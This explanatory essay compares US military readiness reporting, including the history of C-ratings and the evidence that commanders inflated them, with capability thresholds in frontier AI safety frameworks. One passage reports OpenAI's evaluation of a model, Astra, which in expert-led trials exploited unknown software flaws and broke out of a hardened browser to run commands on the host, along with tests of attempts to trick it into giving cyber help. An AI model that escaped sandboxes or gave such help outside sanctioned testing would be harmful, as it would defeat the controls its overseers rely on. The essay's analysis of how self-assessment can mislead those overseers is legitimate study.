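# What military readiness reporting can teach about capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

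## What are readiness ratings and capability thresholds?

Military readiness is the ability of a unit or force to carry out its missions. In the United States, unit commanders regularly grade their own units' readiness and report the grades up the chain of command, where they are used in war plans and budgets. A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards.

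Both systems depend on self-assessment. Commanders grade their own units, and AI companies decide whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. Modern readiness reporting dates from the early 1960s, long enough ago for its faults to show. Official studies record that the grades changed meaning while their labels stayed the same, and that commanders often graded too high. AI companies have published frameworks only since 2023. If self-grading itself causes these two faults, they should appear in the company frameworks too, and the military's attempts to fix them would be worth knowing about. An initial, non-exhaustive search found no published work making this comparison.

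### Who reports readiness, and to whom

For most of its history the United States kept a small army and counted on having time to expand it, so peacetime readiness mattered little. In *Origin and Evolution of Readiness Reporting*, Brinkerhoff and Morton trace the modern reporting system to the Cold War, when the country first maintained large standing forces that might have to fight immediately. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 exposed uneven readiness among Army units, and in August 1963 the Army issued its first service-wide regulation on unit readiness reports. A joint system for all the services followed in 1968.

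Commanders now report at least monthly, according to *Military Readiness* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They enter their ratings in the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS), where the services, the Joint Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense can see them. The law requires the Secretary to measure the forces' capability "in an objective, accurate, and timely manner", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The Secretary reports to Congress twice a year, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sends a separate review in the other two quarters.

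In successive editions of its regulation, the Army alone has given a dozen reasons for collecting this data, according to Brinkerhoff and Morton's list. Some concern information, such as telling national leaders the current state of each unit, and others concern money, such as justifying requests for more resources. One was to indicate how effectively a command manages its resources, which comes close to grading the officer who fills in the form.

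### How a commander arrives at a C-rating

A unit's overall grade is its C-rating. It runs from C-1 (best) to C-4, with C-5 for units that a service has deliberately taken out of action for a time, for example to change their equipment. Four resource areas lie behind it: personnel (P), equipment and supplies on hand (S), equipment condition (R) and training (T). Each area receives a rating from 1 to 4, and the worst of the four becomes the C-rating. Because larger numbers mean a worse state, the rule is simply

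C = max(P, S, R, T).

An average would hide the shortage a war planner most needs to know about. A tank battalion with full crews but no working tanks cannot fight, no matter how high its average score is.

The worst score also decides the personnel rating. Under the joint system of 1979, commanders rated personnel on three measures, each a percentage of what the unit would need in wartime:

| Measure | P-1 | P-2 | P-3 | P-4 |
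|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total strength | at least 90% | at least 80% | at least 70% | under 70% |
| Critical skills | at least 85% | at least 75% | at least 65% | under 65% |
| Senior strength | at least 85% | at least 75% | at least 65% | under 65% |

A unit might have 92% of its total strength, 84% of its critical skills and 88% of its senior personnel. The first and third figures rate a 1. The second rates a 2 because it is one point short of the 85% needed for a 1, so the unit is P-2. Even if its equipment, maintenance and training all rate a 1, the unit is C-2.

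As this example shows, a small change in one measure can change the whole unit's grade. If the unit has 100 critical posts, one more qualified person would raise it to C-1. The formula also discards information. A unit that barely earns a 2 on every measure in every area is also C-2, and a reader in Washington could not tell the two units apart from the grade alone.

The present rules keep this structure. *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness* (Herrera, 2020) describes how much room each area leaves for opinion. Personnel and equipment on hand are mostly counted. For equipment, a commander compares the items the unit holds, or can get within 72 hours, with the number it should have. Equipment condition is the percentage that works. The training rating depends more on opinion, because the commander judges whether each mission-essential task (one the unit must be able to perform to accomplish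 its mission) is trained, needs practice or is untrained. These judgments are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A unit with two trained tasks, two that need practice and one untrained scores 11 out of a possible 15, or 73.3%. That percentage would normally make it T-2, but the single untrained task lowers it to T-3.

Commanders also have some power to raise or lower the final C-rating using their professional judgment, so a unit with P-1, S-1, R-1 and T-3 would start at C-3 but could end up with a different rating. In making that adjustment, the commander applies a standard defined in words. According to Herrera, a C-1 unit can undertake its full wartime missions, a C-2 unit most of them, and a C-3 unit many but not all portions of them. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training first.

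### Rating the mission itself

A C-rating mostly measures what a unit has. A unit can have the means and still be unable to do the job, and its actual orders may differ from the wartime role the Army or Navy organized it for. Herrera describes a squadron with 90% of its aircraft serviceable but without the pilots or mechanics for its mission. DRRS, which the Defense Department ordered in 2002, therefore adds a second rating of whether a unit can perform its tasks and missions.

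This rating has three values. "Yes" means the unit can accomplish the task to the established standards and conditions. "Qualified yes" means it can accomplish all or most of the task to standard under most conditions, and the commander must specify the shortfall. "No" means it cannot do so at present. Commanders rate each task first and then the mission as a whole, but no formula derives the mission rating from the task ratings. The commander must support the mission rating with evidence that higher headquarters can see, and GAO lists observed performance, available resources and military judgment as the proper basis for that rating.

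The military uses two kinds of readiness rating side by side. One is calculated mostly from inputs, such as personnel and equipment, with some room for judgment. The other rates what matters, whether the unit can carry out its mission, and rests largely on the commander's judgment. The AI frameworks look more like the second.

### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

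OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the usual sequence. It begins with a threat, meaning a specific path by which a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria.

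OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each of these areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases a risk that already exists. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

Staff next run automated tests and compare the results with scores, set in advance, that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available supporting software, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even then, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

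An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the model has crossed the High threshold, the company must have matching safeguards in place before release. If it has crossed the Critical threshold, the safeguards must already be in place during development. The group also assesses those safeguards, using a second report on how well each one works and how much risk remains. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The company therefore makes separate judgments about its model's capability and the strength of its own safeguards.

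The thresholds are written as sentences, as examples from three companies show. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". A second criterion for the same level concerns finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. (OpenAI applied this wording in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.) As worded in February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns models that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn,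 King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

None of these thresholds works like the 85% line for critical skills. Anthropic's includes a number, a doubling, but no instrument measures the pace of AI progress as directly as a roster gives a headcount. Some companies rely on scores (METR singles out xAI and Magic), but for the three quoted here, the last step from test results to a finding takes judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the AI research threshold, a conclusion known as a rule-out. In the same notice, it wrote that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would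 like".

A case from 2026 shows the whole sequence. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further testing that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While working on that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

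OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. When the company tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after the failed rule-out (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The episode is evidence that a company will sometimes report an unwelcome finding about its own product. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's judgment of its safeguards was sound, because the company also wanted to release the model.

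### How the two systems correspond

| | Military readiness | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The unit's commander | The company that built the model |
| Standard | Wartime requirements; mission-essential tasks | Capability thresholds; safeguard standards |
| Evidence | Headcounts, equipment records, exercises | Model evaluations, expert assessment, safeguard tests |
| Welcome result | A high rating | Threshold not reached, or safeguards sufficient |
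| Optimistic error | Rating a unit readier than it is | Underrating capability, or overrating safeguards |

A high readiness rating is good news for the commander who sends it, but a finding of high capability is bad news for a company because it brings obligations such as tighter security, restrictions on customers, and perhaps a delay. An inflated readiness report therefore corresponds to a capability finding that is too low. Both errors are "optimistic" in the sense that they describe a better state of affairs than the evidence supports.

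A company can be optimistic in judging its safeguards or in judging its model's capabilities. The safeguards judgment is closer to a military readiness rating. A company that finds its protections sufficient is claiming that they can do the job they may have to do, much as a commander does by answering "yes" in DRRS. The capability judgment has no exact equivalent in readiness reporting. It most resembles an estimate of the enemy's strength, which determines how much readiness is enough. An error there does extra damage, because a company that wrongly concludes that its model has not reached a threshold has no duty under its framework to show that it could meet the stronger safeguard standard.

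Gaps in the evidence also have opposite effects on the two measures. A post without a qualified person in it lowers a personnel rating, whereas a capability test that fails to draw out what a model can do makes the model look safer. Poor testing can therefore produce an optimistic result even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI tries to correct for this by using models that rarely refuse and treating results as a lower bound.

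The incentives can also run in the other direction. A commander who wants more people or spare parts has a reason to report a low rating, and the Army said that one purpose of the reports was to justify such requests. An AI company may want the public to hear that its new model is powerful. We can tell which incentive is stronger only by looking at each reporting system's record.

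## How did the definitions of military readiness change?

Readiness ratings from different years are comparable only if the grades kept their meaning. The Army has called its best grade C-1 since 1962. Over the next four decades, officials repeatedly changed the rules for earning it, and sometimes changed only its description.

### C-1 in the Army

The Continental Army Command, which oversaw Army units in the continental United States, wrote the first definition in 1962. It reserved C-1 for units that could go into combat without more people, equipment or training. Units at C-2, C-3 and C-4 also counted as combat ready to some degree, and their grade depended on how long they would need to reach C-1. C-5 was for new or reorganized units.

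These meanings later changed. The Army's first service-wide regulation, issued in 1963, made C-5 the grade for a unit that was not combat ready. The second edition, eight months later, dropped C-5 and defined the remaining grades by percentages. C-5 returned in 1979, in the joint system for all the services, with the meaning it has now, that a unit is deliberately out of action. By then C-4, once a degree of readiness, was labelled "Not Combat Ready", so a C-4 from 1980 does not mean the same thing as a C-4 from 1962.

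Brinkerhoff and Morton count 14 versions of the Army regulation between 1963 and 1997 and attribute the revisions to lasting dissatisfaction with the system. Some editions mainly changed who had to report. In the mid-1960s, the Army excused units that were in Vietnam or on their way there. Other editions changed the evidence used for ratings. Until 1971, the training rating was based on tests, inspections and exercises. After that, commanders estimated how long their unit would need to become fully trained, assuming it first received all the qualified soldiers it lacked. An Army War College team found in 1976 that these estimates tended to match the unit's personnel or equipment rating, so the training rating added little information.

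The 1964 edition stated that the Army needed more ready units than its budget could support. It gave each unit two targets: the readiness its missions called for and the readiness its command could afford. The 1969 edition dropped both and made the commander's target the level of people and equipment that the Army had authorized for the unit. A unit could meet that target in full and still have far fewer soldiers or much less equipment than it would need in a war.

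### The 1979 switch to wartime requirements

The first joint system, the Force Status and Identity Report (FORSTAT), began in 1968. It gave every unit in the armed forces an identification code and set common categories for reporting readiness. Each service still chose its own criteria, and the Air Force used different ones for each of eight kinds of unit.

In 1979 the Unit Status and Identity Report (UNITREP) replaced FORSTAT. UNITREP introduced the common percentages described earlier, such as 90% of total strength for a P-1. Units also began comparing their people and equipment with their wartime requirement instead of their peacetime authorization, as they had under FORSTAT.

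Suppose a battalion needs 1,000 soldiers in wartime, the Army authorizes 800 in peacetime, and 760 are present. The battalion has 95% of its authorized strength but only 76% of its required strength. On the 1979 scale for total strength, 95% earns a P-1 and 76% earns a P-3. Because the worst resource area sets the overall grade, measuring against the requirement means the battalion can be no better than C-3, even though it has the same number of soldiers.

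The two percentages are linked by a simple product:

share of wartime requirement = share of authorization filled × (authorization ÷ wartime requirement).

The commander has some influence over how many authorized posts are filled, but the Army sets the ratio of authorized posts to wartime posts. If it authorizes 80% of wartime strength, a battalion with every authorized post filled still rates only P-2. The switch made no difference for units whose authorized strength already equaled their wartime requirement.

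The official reasons for UNITREP were greater accuracy, more uniformity among the services and closer relevance to wartime missions. According to Brinkerhoff and Morton's summary of *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that senior officials changed the reporting system because low ratings embarrassed them. The switch from peacetime to wartime requirements fits his argument poorly, because that change alone could only lower a unit's rating or leave it unchanged. Low ratings can help justify a larger budget, so officials may still have had self-interested motives, but the official explanation fits this change better than Betts's does. His argument is stronger for what happened next.

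### More money, flat ratings

Between 1980 and 1985, the Defense Department's budget authority, the sum Congress allowed it to commit, grew by 51% after inflation. Early in 1984, Pentagon officials noticed that the UNITREP ratings did not show the improvement they believed this money was buying. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up a task force that April to reexamine the system. In February 1985 he wrote to Senator Sam Nunn that UNITREP was "decidedly not useful to measure trends in Defense readiness". The journalist Michael Gordon wrote that the Pentagon had chosen to blame the rating system for its unwelcome results.

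Weinberger's argument had some merit. GAO's *Measuring Military Capability* (1986) concluded that UNITREP data were not necessarily comparable between units or reporting periods, and that they did not measure whether a unit could accomplish its combat missions. The department had also adopted a four-part definition of military capability: the number of units, the modernity of their weapons, their readiness, and their ability to keep fighting. New tanks could greatly improve modernity without changing any readiness rating.

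But other measures besides UNITREP had also barely moved. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, compared 1980 with 1985 using other indicators, including numbers of weapons and the share of aircraft fit to fly a mission. CBO's director told a House panel that most aspects of capability had improved, though few markedly (Penner, 1985, *Statement of Rudolph G. Penner*). This makes it hard to dismiss the flat UNITREP ratings as a quirk of one reporting system.

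CBO first points to how the department spent the money. Funding for investment, mostly new weapons, rose by 96%, while funding for operations and maintenance rose by 34% and for military personnel by only 12%. Weapons take two to five years to arrive after Congress funds them, and they then add slowly to a very large existing stock. In Penner's example, equipment lasts 20 years, so replacing worn-out items costs 5% of the stock's value each year. Doubling the purchasing budget expands the stock by 5% a year, and at that rate the stock takes more than 14 years to double.

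The services were also buying more expensive weapons. Compared with 1977 to 1980, spending on missiles in 1982 to 1985 was 90% higher after inflation, but the number of missiles bought rose by only 6%. Spending on aircraft rose by 75%, and the number bought rose by 9%. Some of the difference paid for better quality, which the number bought doesn't measure, and some covered unexpected cost increases.

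Delay is a weaker excuse for the operations and maintenance budget, which *Defense Spending* (Thomas, 1985), the CBO paper behind Penner's testimony, expected to produce quicker and more nearly proportionate results. Yet the Defense Department described the overall share of mission-capable equipment as "steady or slightly increasing". Penner called this a concern but cautioned that nobody understood very well how an extra dollar affected the figure. Some measures did improve substantially. The share of Air Force fighter and attack aircraft able to perform a mission rose from 62% to 73%, and the share of Army recruits with a high school diploma rose from 54% to 90%. A personnel rating based on how many posts are filled would reflect little of the improvement in recruits' education.

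The services hold reserves of spare parts, fuel, food and medical supplies for a long war. Between 1980 and 1985 the value of these reserves grew by 106%, before adjusting for inflation, but the services raised their objectives by 118%. Reserves that covered half of the objective in 1980 would have covered only about 47% of it in 1985. The objectives rose because the new weapons needed much more expensive parts. Penner found no sign that planners had begun to assume a longer war. A measured shortage can therefore grow for a good reason, even while the forces build larger reserves.

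The Pentagon did not welcome the findings. Its spokesman, Robert Sims, suggested that some people who questioned readiness were doing a disservice to Congress and the armed forces (*The Nation*, Los Angeles Times, 1985).

### From "combat ready" to "resources and training"

Weinberger's task force had meanwhile proposed five changes to UNITREP. The largest would have rated a unit's readiness separately from its ability to operate without resupply, and used the lower of the two ratings as its overall grade. Another would have compared the number of trained aircrews in every flying unit with the full number it would need in wartime. Charles Groover, the task force's civilian co-chairman, considered these five changes the minimum. He expected outsiders to keep using the data to judge trends, no matter how often the department protested that it had not designed the system for that purpose.

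The Army and the Air Force agreed to the proposals, but the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff opposed all or most of them. Their opposition defeated the proposals in June 1985. Weinberger then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a revision or a substitute.

This led to the Status of Resources and Training System (SORTS) in 1986. Brinkerhoff and Morton report that SORTS kept the method of calculating C-ratings. But the "C" now stood for "category" instead of "combat", and the grades described how much of its wartime mission a unit could perform.

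| | C-1 | C-4 | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, 1962 | Fully prepared for combat | Combat ready to some degree | Time needed to reach C-1 |
| UNITREP, 1979 | Fully combat ready | Not combat ready | Wartime requirement |
| SORTS, 1986 | Can undertake its full wartime missions | Needs more resources or training first | Wartime requirement |

Betts's explanation fits this change well. The department had just been through a public argument about poor ratings. The proposals to change the calculation failed, but new wording was adopted under which a senior official no longer had to tell Congress that a given number of units were "not combat ready".

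The new wording was also closer to what the formula counts. GAO later described SORTS as measuring how far units "possess the required resources and are trained to undertake their wartime missions". The people who chose the wording may have wanted both accuracy and convenience, and the record does not show which mattered more to them. GAO itself still used the old reading in 1997, when it summarized C-1 as meaning that a unit "can undertake" its full wartime mission, which is a claim about what the unit can do.

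In 1997 the department renamed the system Global SORTS when it moved the database onto a newer computer network. The concepts and calculations did not change in any major way that time.

### The 1999 definitions

By then the C-levels were also used to rate whole organizations. In December 1994 the Joint Staff began the Joint Monthly Readiness Review, in which the services, the regional commands and the defense agencies rated themselves from C-1 to C-4. These grades were separate from the ratings of individual units, and for several years the services used one set of definitions and the commands and agencies used another.

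A revision in July 1999 merged the two sets of definitions. The official reasons were reasonable. Everyone would use the same definitions, which would no longer refer to outside help because the review was meant to identify problems, not possible fixes. The revision also made the worst grade, C-4, harder to receive. Before the revision, an organization was C-4 if major deficiencies prevented it from meeting "some assigned missions". Afterward, the deficiencies had to "preclude satisfactory mission accomplishment", and an organization that could not perform "some portions of required missions" was C-3.

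A service that could carry out most but not all of its missions could therefore move from C-4 to C-3 without improving. This is open to some argument, because the old C-4 definition described deficiencies as "major" and the new C-3 definition describes them as "significant". But neither of the official reasons for the change required making C-4 easier to avoid.

### Rating the Afghan forces

In Afghanistan, advisors from the US-led coalition, rather than the units' own commanders, rated the army and police units the coalition was building. The coalition still had a stake in the ratings because it planned to hand over security to these forces by the end of 2014.

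On the early scale, the top grade meant a unit could operate independently. In 2010 the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, SIGAR, found that the system had overstated what units could do and that top-rated units had not shown they could sustain independent operations. GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007) had raised the same problem in Iraq, questioning how any Iraqi unit could count as independent when the support it relied on was not fully developed. Travis Sharp quotes GAO calling the classification "confusing and misleading".

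The coalition replaced the Afghan scale in April 2010 and revised the new one repeatedly, with the most important revision in August 2011. *Afghanistan Security* (Johnson and Pickup, 2012), a GAO testimony, reports that the highest grade had until then been "independent", for a unit that could plan, carry out and sustain all its missions without coalition help. The coalition changed the highest grade to "independent with advisors", for a unit that could call on coalition forces when necessary. It also lowered the minimum level of personnel and equipment from 85% of the authorized level to 75% and dropped certain requirements for validating a unit's rating.

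In April 2012 the Defense Department reported that the number of top-rated units had risen to 15 of 219 in the army and 39 of 435 in the police. It acknowledged that the increase was partly due to the changed rules.

However, a later audit, SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), found that the standards behind the overall grades stayed generally consistent, even though the coalition changed the grades' titles or colors four times between April 2010 and August 2011. Some standards for particular areas became looser and others stricter. The army's equipment threshold for the second-highest grade fell from 85% to 75%. For police training, the third-highest grade went from requiring basic training for more than 33% of personnel to requiring it for at least 50%. Coalition officials said they had changed the grades because the old ones had become inflated and the assessors did not understand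 the differences between them.

That explanation is plausible for the stricter police standard, but it does not explain why a top-rated unit needed fewer people and less equipment after August 2011. The new title described units that still depended on help more fairly, which partly answered the criticism of 2010. The coalition could have been just as candid by keeping "independent" as the top grade and leaving it nearly empty, but rewording the grade kept the highest category within units' reach.

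The definitions then stayed fixed until July 2013, so we can see the separate effect of advisors no longer assessing many units as coalition troops withdrew. The counts in the table are SIGAR's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Army, early 2012 | Army, mid-2013 | Police, early 2012 | Police, mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated units | 20 | 93 | 65 | 64 |
| Units assessed | 200 | 195 | 342 | 116 |
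| Units not assessed | 4 | 121 | 24 | 401 |
| Top-rated, share of assessed | 10% | 48% | 19% | 55% |
| Top-rated, share of all | 10% | 29% | 18% | 12% |

Ratings can mislead when the set of assessed units changes. The share of assessed police units with the top rating almost tripled, even though the number of top-rated units fell by one, because most of the other units were no longer assessed. In the army, the number of top-rated units rose more than fourfold. Assessing fewer units cannot increase that number, so either army units improved or the advisors rated them more generously.

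### Telling four kinds of change apart

Four different things can happen when officials redefine a rating.

A revision to the definitions can **move the reference standard**, so that the same unit gets a different grade. It can **relabel a grade** without changing the rule for assigning it, or **narrow the scope** so that fewer units or questions count toward the result. It can also be a **real correction**, which makes the grade better evidence of whether units can do their jobs. Corrections often move the standard, as in 1979, so one revision can belong to two of these groups.

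The most useful test is to rate the same units under both the old and new rules on the same day.

| Result of rating the same units twice | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some units receive a different grade | Moved reference standard | Peacetime authorizations to wartime requirements, 1979 |
| Every unit keeps its grade, under a different description | Relabelled grade | "Combat" to "category" levels, 1986 |
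| Some units or areas no longer receive a grade | Narrowed scope | Army units in Vietnam, 1960s |
| New grades match actual performance better than the old ones | Real correction | Probably the 1979 switch |

Telling whether a change in the rules is a correction requires evidence from outside the rating system, such as results from exercises, inspections or combat. If units that the new rules downgrade also do worse in exercises than units that keep their grade, the new rules measure something the old ones missed. Whether ratings rose or fell is weaker evidence. A revision that makes the people who wrote it look worse deserves more trust than one that makes them look better, but low ratings can also help someone argue for more funding.

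The double rating also separates a change in the rules from a change in the units:

reported change = (new rules, later date − old rules, later date) + (old rules, later date − old rules, earlier date).

The first parenthesis is the effect of the new rules, and the second is the change in the units themselves. Suppose 10 units held the top grade last year and 15 hold it this year under the new rules. If 11 would have earned it this year under the old rules, the new rules account for four of the five additional units and real improvement accounts for one.

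A report should check separately which units were assessed, because a unit that nobody assesses has no grade under either set of rules. It should give the number of units left out and calculate shares with and without them, as in the Afghan table.

The Defense Department said that the Afghan revision of August 2011 explained part of the increase. Measuring that part would have required rating the April 2012 units by the earlier "independent" standard as well. Without that second rating, the revision could account for a few of the added units or nearly all of them.

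## Why did commanders rate their units too high?

A rating with a fixed definition can still mislead if the person applying it reports a better state than the evidence supports. Army officers have complained about this for decades, and several studies have recorded their complaints. These studies explain well why a commander might rate a unit too high, but they offer much weaker evidence on how often this happened and by how much.

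### What officers told researchers

In 1976 a team at the Army War College studied whether the Army's readiness reports were accurate. The team anonymously surveyed a statistically sound sample of Army personnel and confidentially interviewed more than 1,200 people. *Independent Review of DoD's Readiness Reporting System* (Tillson, Atwell and colleagues, 2000), which contains Brinkerhoff and Morton's history, summarizes the results. Seventy percent of survey respondents disagreed that a unit's report reflects its true condition. People of every rank were dissatisfied, but the lower ranks more so. One major told the team that captains and lieutenants saw the report as "the big lie to save the Colonel's career". Four in ten respondents had faced what they considered unjustified pressure to raise a rating, and more than eight in ten had heard others talk about such pressure.

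This is good evidence that distrust was common, because the sample was sound and nobody had to sign their answers. It does not measure inflation, because a report can also misstate a unit's condition by being too low or because the formula ignores something important. The question about pressure does concern inflation, but it counts people, not reports. Suppose everyone surveyed had filed 18 monthly reports. If the four in ten who faced pressure each faced it once, it would have affected about 2% of all reports. If they faced it every month, it would have affected 40%. The figure for hearsay is even weaker evidence, because many people can hear about the same incident. Also, the team's task was to look for weaknesses, and it warned readers not to conclude that everything about the system was bad.

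A second War College group studied the subject in 1999, surveying and interviewing officers at two Army colleges and senior sergeants at the Army's academy for sergeants major. Two-thirds thought institutional and command influence affected the system. Some wrote that higher headquarters pressed commanders to change their reports, or that each command had its own norms. The group blamed subjective measures, Army culture and a distorted "can do" attitude.

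The 1999 sample was narrower, covering only people at Army schools. The question was also different, and a person can believe that a system is open to influence without having felt any. The two studies therefore cannot show whether the problem grew or shrank over those 23 years.

Evidence from outside the Army came in March 1997, when GAO testified that formal readiness reports sometimes showed forces in a better state than other information from the field seemed to justify. Congressional staff had visited units and heard concerns very different from the official assessments. GAO said this implied that the reporting system was "overly optimistic". Because it compares two accounts of the same forces, this testimony is better evidence of the direction of the error than a survey about trust.

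Even so, a gap like this can arise without anyone inflating a rating. GAO also criticized SORTS for showing readiness only at a single moment and for using too few indicators. A commander might correctly report a C-1 today while worrying that the unit will run short of spare parts next year. The people who raise concerns with a visitor from Congress may also be more worried than their colleagues.

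### What discussion groups can show

The frankest accounts come from *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015). Wong and Gerras, retired Army officers who taught at West Point and later joined the Army War College, spoke with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff officers, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many officers began by denying that they had ever filed a false report. Hints to the contrary usually emerged after about 20 minutes, and once officers conceded that they sometimes misrepresented the truth, they made further admissions more easily.

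One captain said his unit had reported for months that 90% of its vehicles were ready, although he knew they would all break down if ordered to move the next day. A colonel said that ratings of foreign partner forces dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose again as it prepared to leave, which made every tour look like a success. This habit could explain part of the increase in top-rated Afghan army units as coalition troops withdrew.

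Evidence of this kind can show that a practice exists, that it occurs across many ranks and places, and how people justify it, but not how common it is. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, and they give no count of how many officers admitted or denied misreporting. They asked evasive officers for specifics, which may have uncovered the truth but may also have favored people with a story to tell. In a group, one admission can make the next person more honest or more eager to match it. The monograph includes no check of these stories against unit records.

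Most of the examples also concern mandatory training and routine paperwork, not C-ratings. Officers told Wong and Gerras that they took more care with reports that mattered, such as a request to evacuate casualties or information a commander would use for an important decision. So a C-rating might get more care than a form for a soldier going on leave. But the captain with the unreliable vehicles thought his readiness figure only filled a box on a slide.

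### The rating as a grade for the commander

The 1976 team found that many commanders believed their superiors judged them by comparing their unit's C-rating with those of other units, and doubted that anyone paid much attention to the written remarks. These beliefs would give a commander a strong reason to protect the rating and little reason to explain it in the remarks.

*GSORTS and CRS* (Marquand, 2001), a paper by a Navy officer studying at the Naval War College, describes inflated ratings as a "report card" effect. Similar units generally get about the same training and resources, so when one commander reports a certain level of readiness, the others want to look at least as capable. Their superior can then use the ratings to compare them, even though Defense Department policy forbids this.

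The Army tried to limit the effect in its 1978 regulation. Since 1973, commanders up to division level had been able to change the ratings of the units below them if they could influence those units' readiness. The regulation withdrew that power and said that the reports were a management tool, not an evaluation of commanders. Yet two decades later, most of those surveyed at the Army schools still saw command influence, which superiors can exert without changing a rating themselves, by letting subordinates know which rating they want.

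Competition also makes honest reporting riskier for a commander when others inflate their numbers. In Wong and Gerras's discussions, one officer imagined being the only company commander to report truthfully that 85% of the soldiers had completed a course, when every other company reported 100%. The honest commander would look like the bad leader. Officers worried more about standing out because the Army was shrinking and they were competing for fewer places.

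### High ratings that obey the rules

Some battalion and company commanders told the 1976 team that they felt they had to use all the flexibility in the regulation to calculate the highest rating they could. The team said the commanders' reports met the letter of the regulation and were "not false reports in that sense", but the commanders believed the reports gave a distorted picture.

The training rating shows how this can work under the present rules. A single untrained task can hold an otherwise T-2 unit at T-3. Suppose the unit has rehearsed that task once, with mixed results. Two honest officers could disagree about whether the task is "untrained" or "needs practice". If the commander chooses "needs practice", the unit rises to at least T-2, and if training was its only weak area, its overall rating rises from C-3 to at least C-2.

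A commander who settles a doubt in the unit's favor may be making a reasonable choice, and nobody checking the arithmetic would find a mistake. But if hundreds of commanders settle every doubt this way, the combined ratings will be too high even though no single report is false.

A false report is different because its author knows it is untrue. Wong and Gerras heard about nine-soldier squads that had one member take an online course nine times so that each soldier would have a certificate. Punishment can deter that, at least when someone finds out, but it does little about a commander who stays within the rules, because there is no offense to prove. The captain's vehicle report falls somewhere in between. If the vehicles ran on the day of the report, 90% may have been technically correct, but it still misled anyone who planned to use them.

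### More requirements than time

A 2002 Army War College study, cited by Wong and Gerras, found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 training days available. A company that used every available day could have completed about 86% of the requirement, unless it combined some tasks or cut them short. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could finish all their mandatory tasks.

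Commanders rarely felt free to report that they had not finished the required tasks. Higher headquarters had set each requirement separately, and each looked reasonable by itself, so admitting that any task was unfinished looked like the unit's own failure. Junior leaders had to decide which tasks the unit would really do and which it would only report as done.

Reporting deadlines added to the problem. One colonel described a brigade whose report was due on Friday. Its battalions sent their reports on Thursday and the companies sent theirs on Wednesday, so the companies had to describe events that had not happened yet. Everyone involved, including the battalion commander, knew the reports were inaccurate.

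Wong and Gerras argue that such routines weaken officers' sense that a signature is a promise. They borrow the term "ethical fading" from behavioral research to describe how people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. Officers might feel uneasy the first time they sign for counseling that never took place, but not after dozens of similar forms. Distance from superiors also contributes, since it is easier to tick a box than to tell a superior something false face to face.

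### Caveats lost on the way up

A commander can submit a high rating along with a frank warning, but the warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and a single letter and number is easier to pass on than a paragraph of remarks. In 1998 GAO found that the Defense Department's quarterly readiness reports to Congress accurately reflected the briefings given to senior officials. But the reports combined so much information that they described problems only vaguely, and the department did not intend them to highlight those of individual units. Congress could therefore receive an accurate account of what senior officials had heard and still lack the details it needed.

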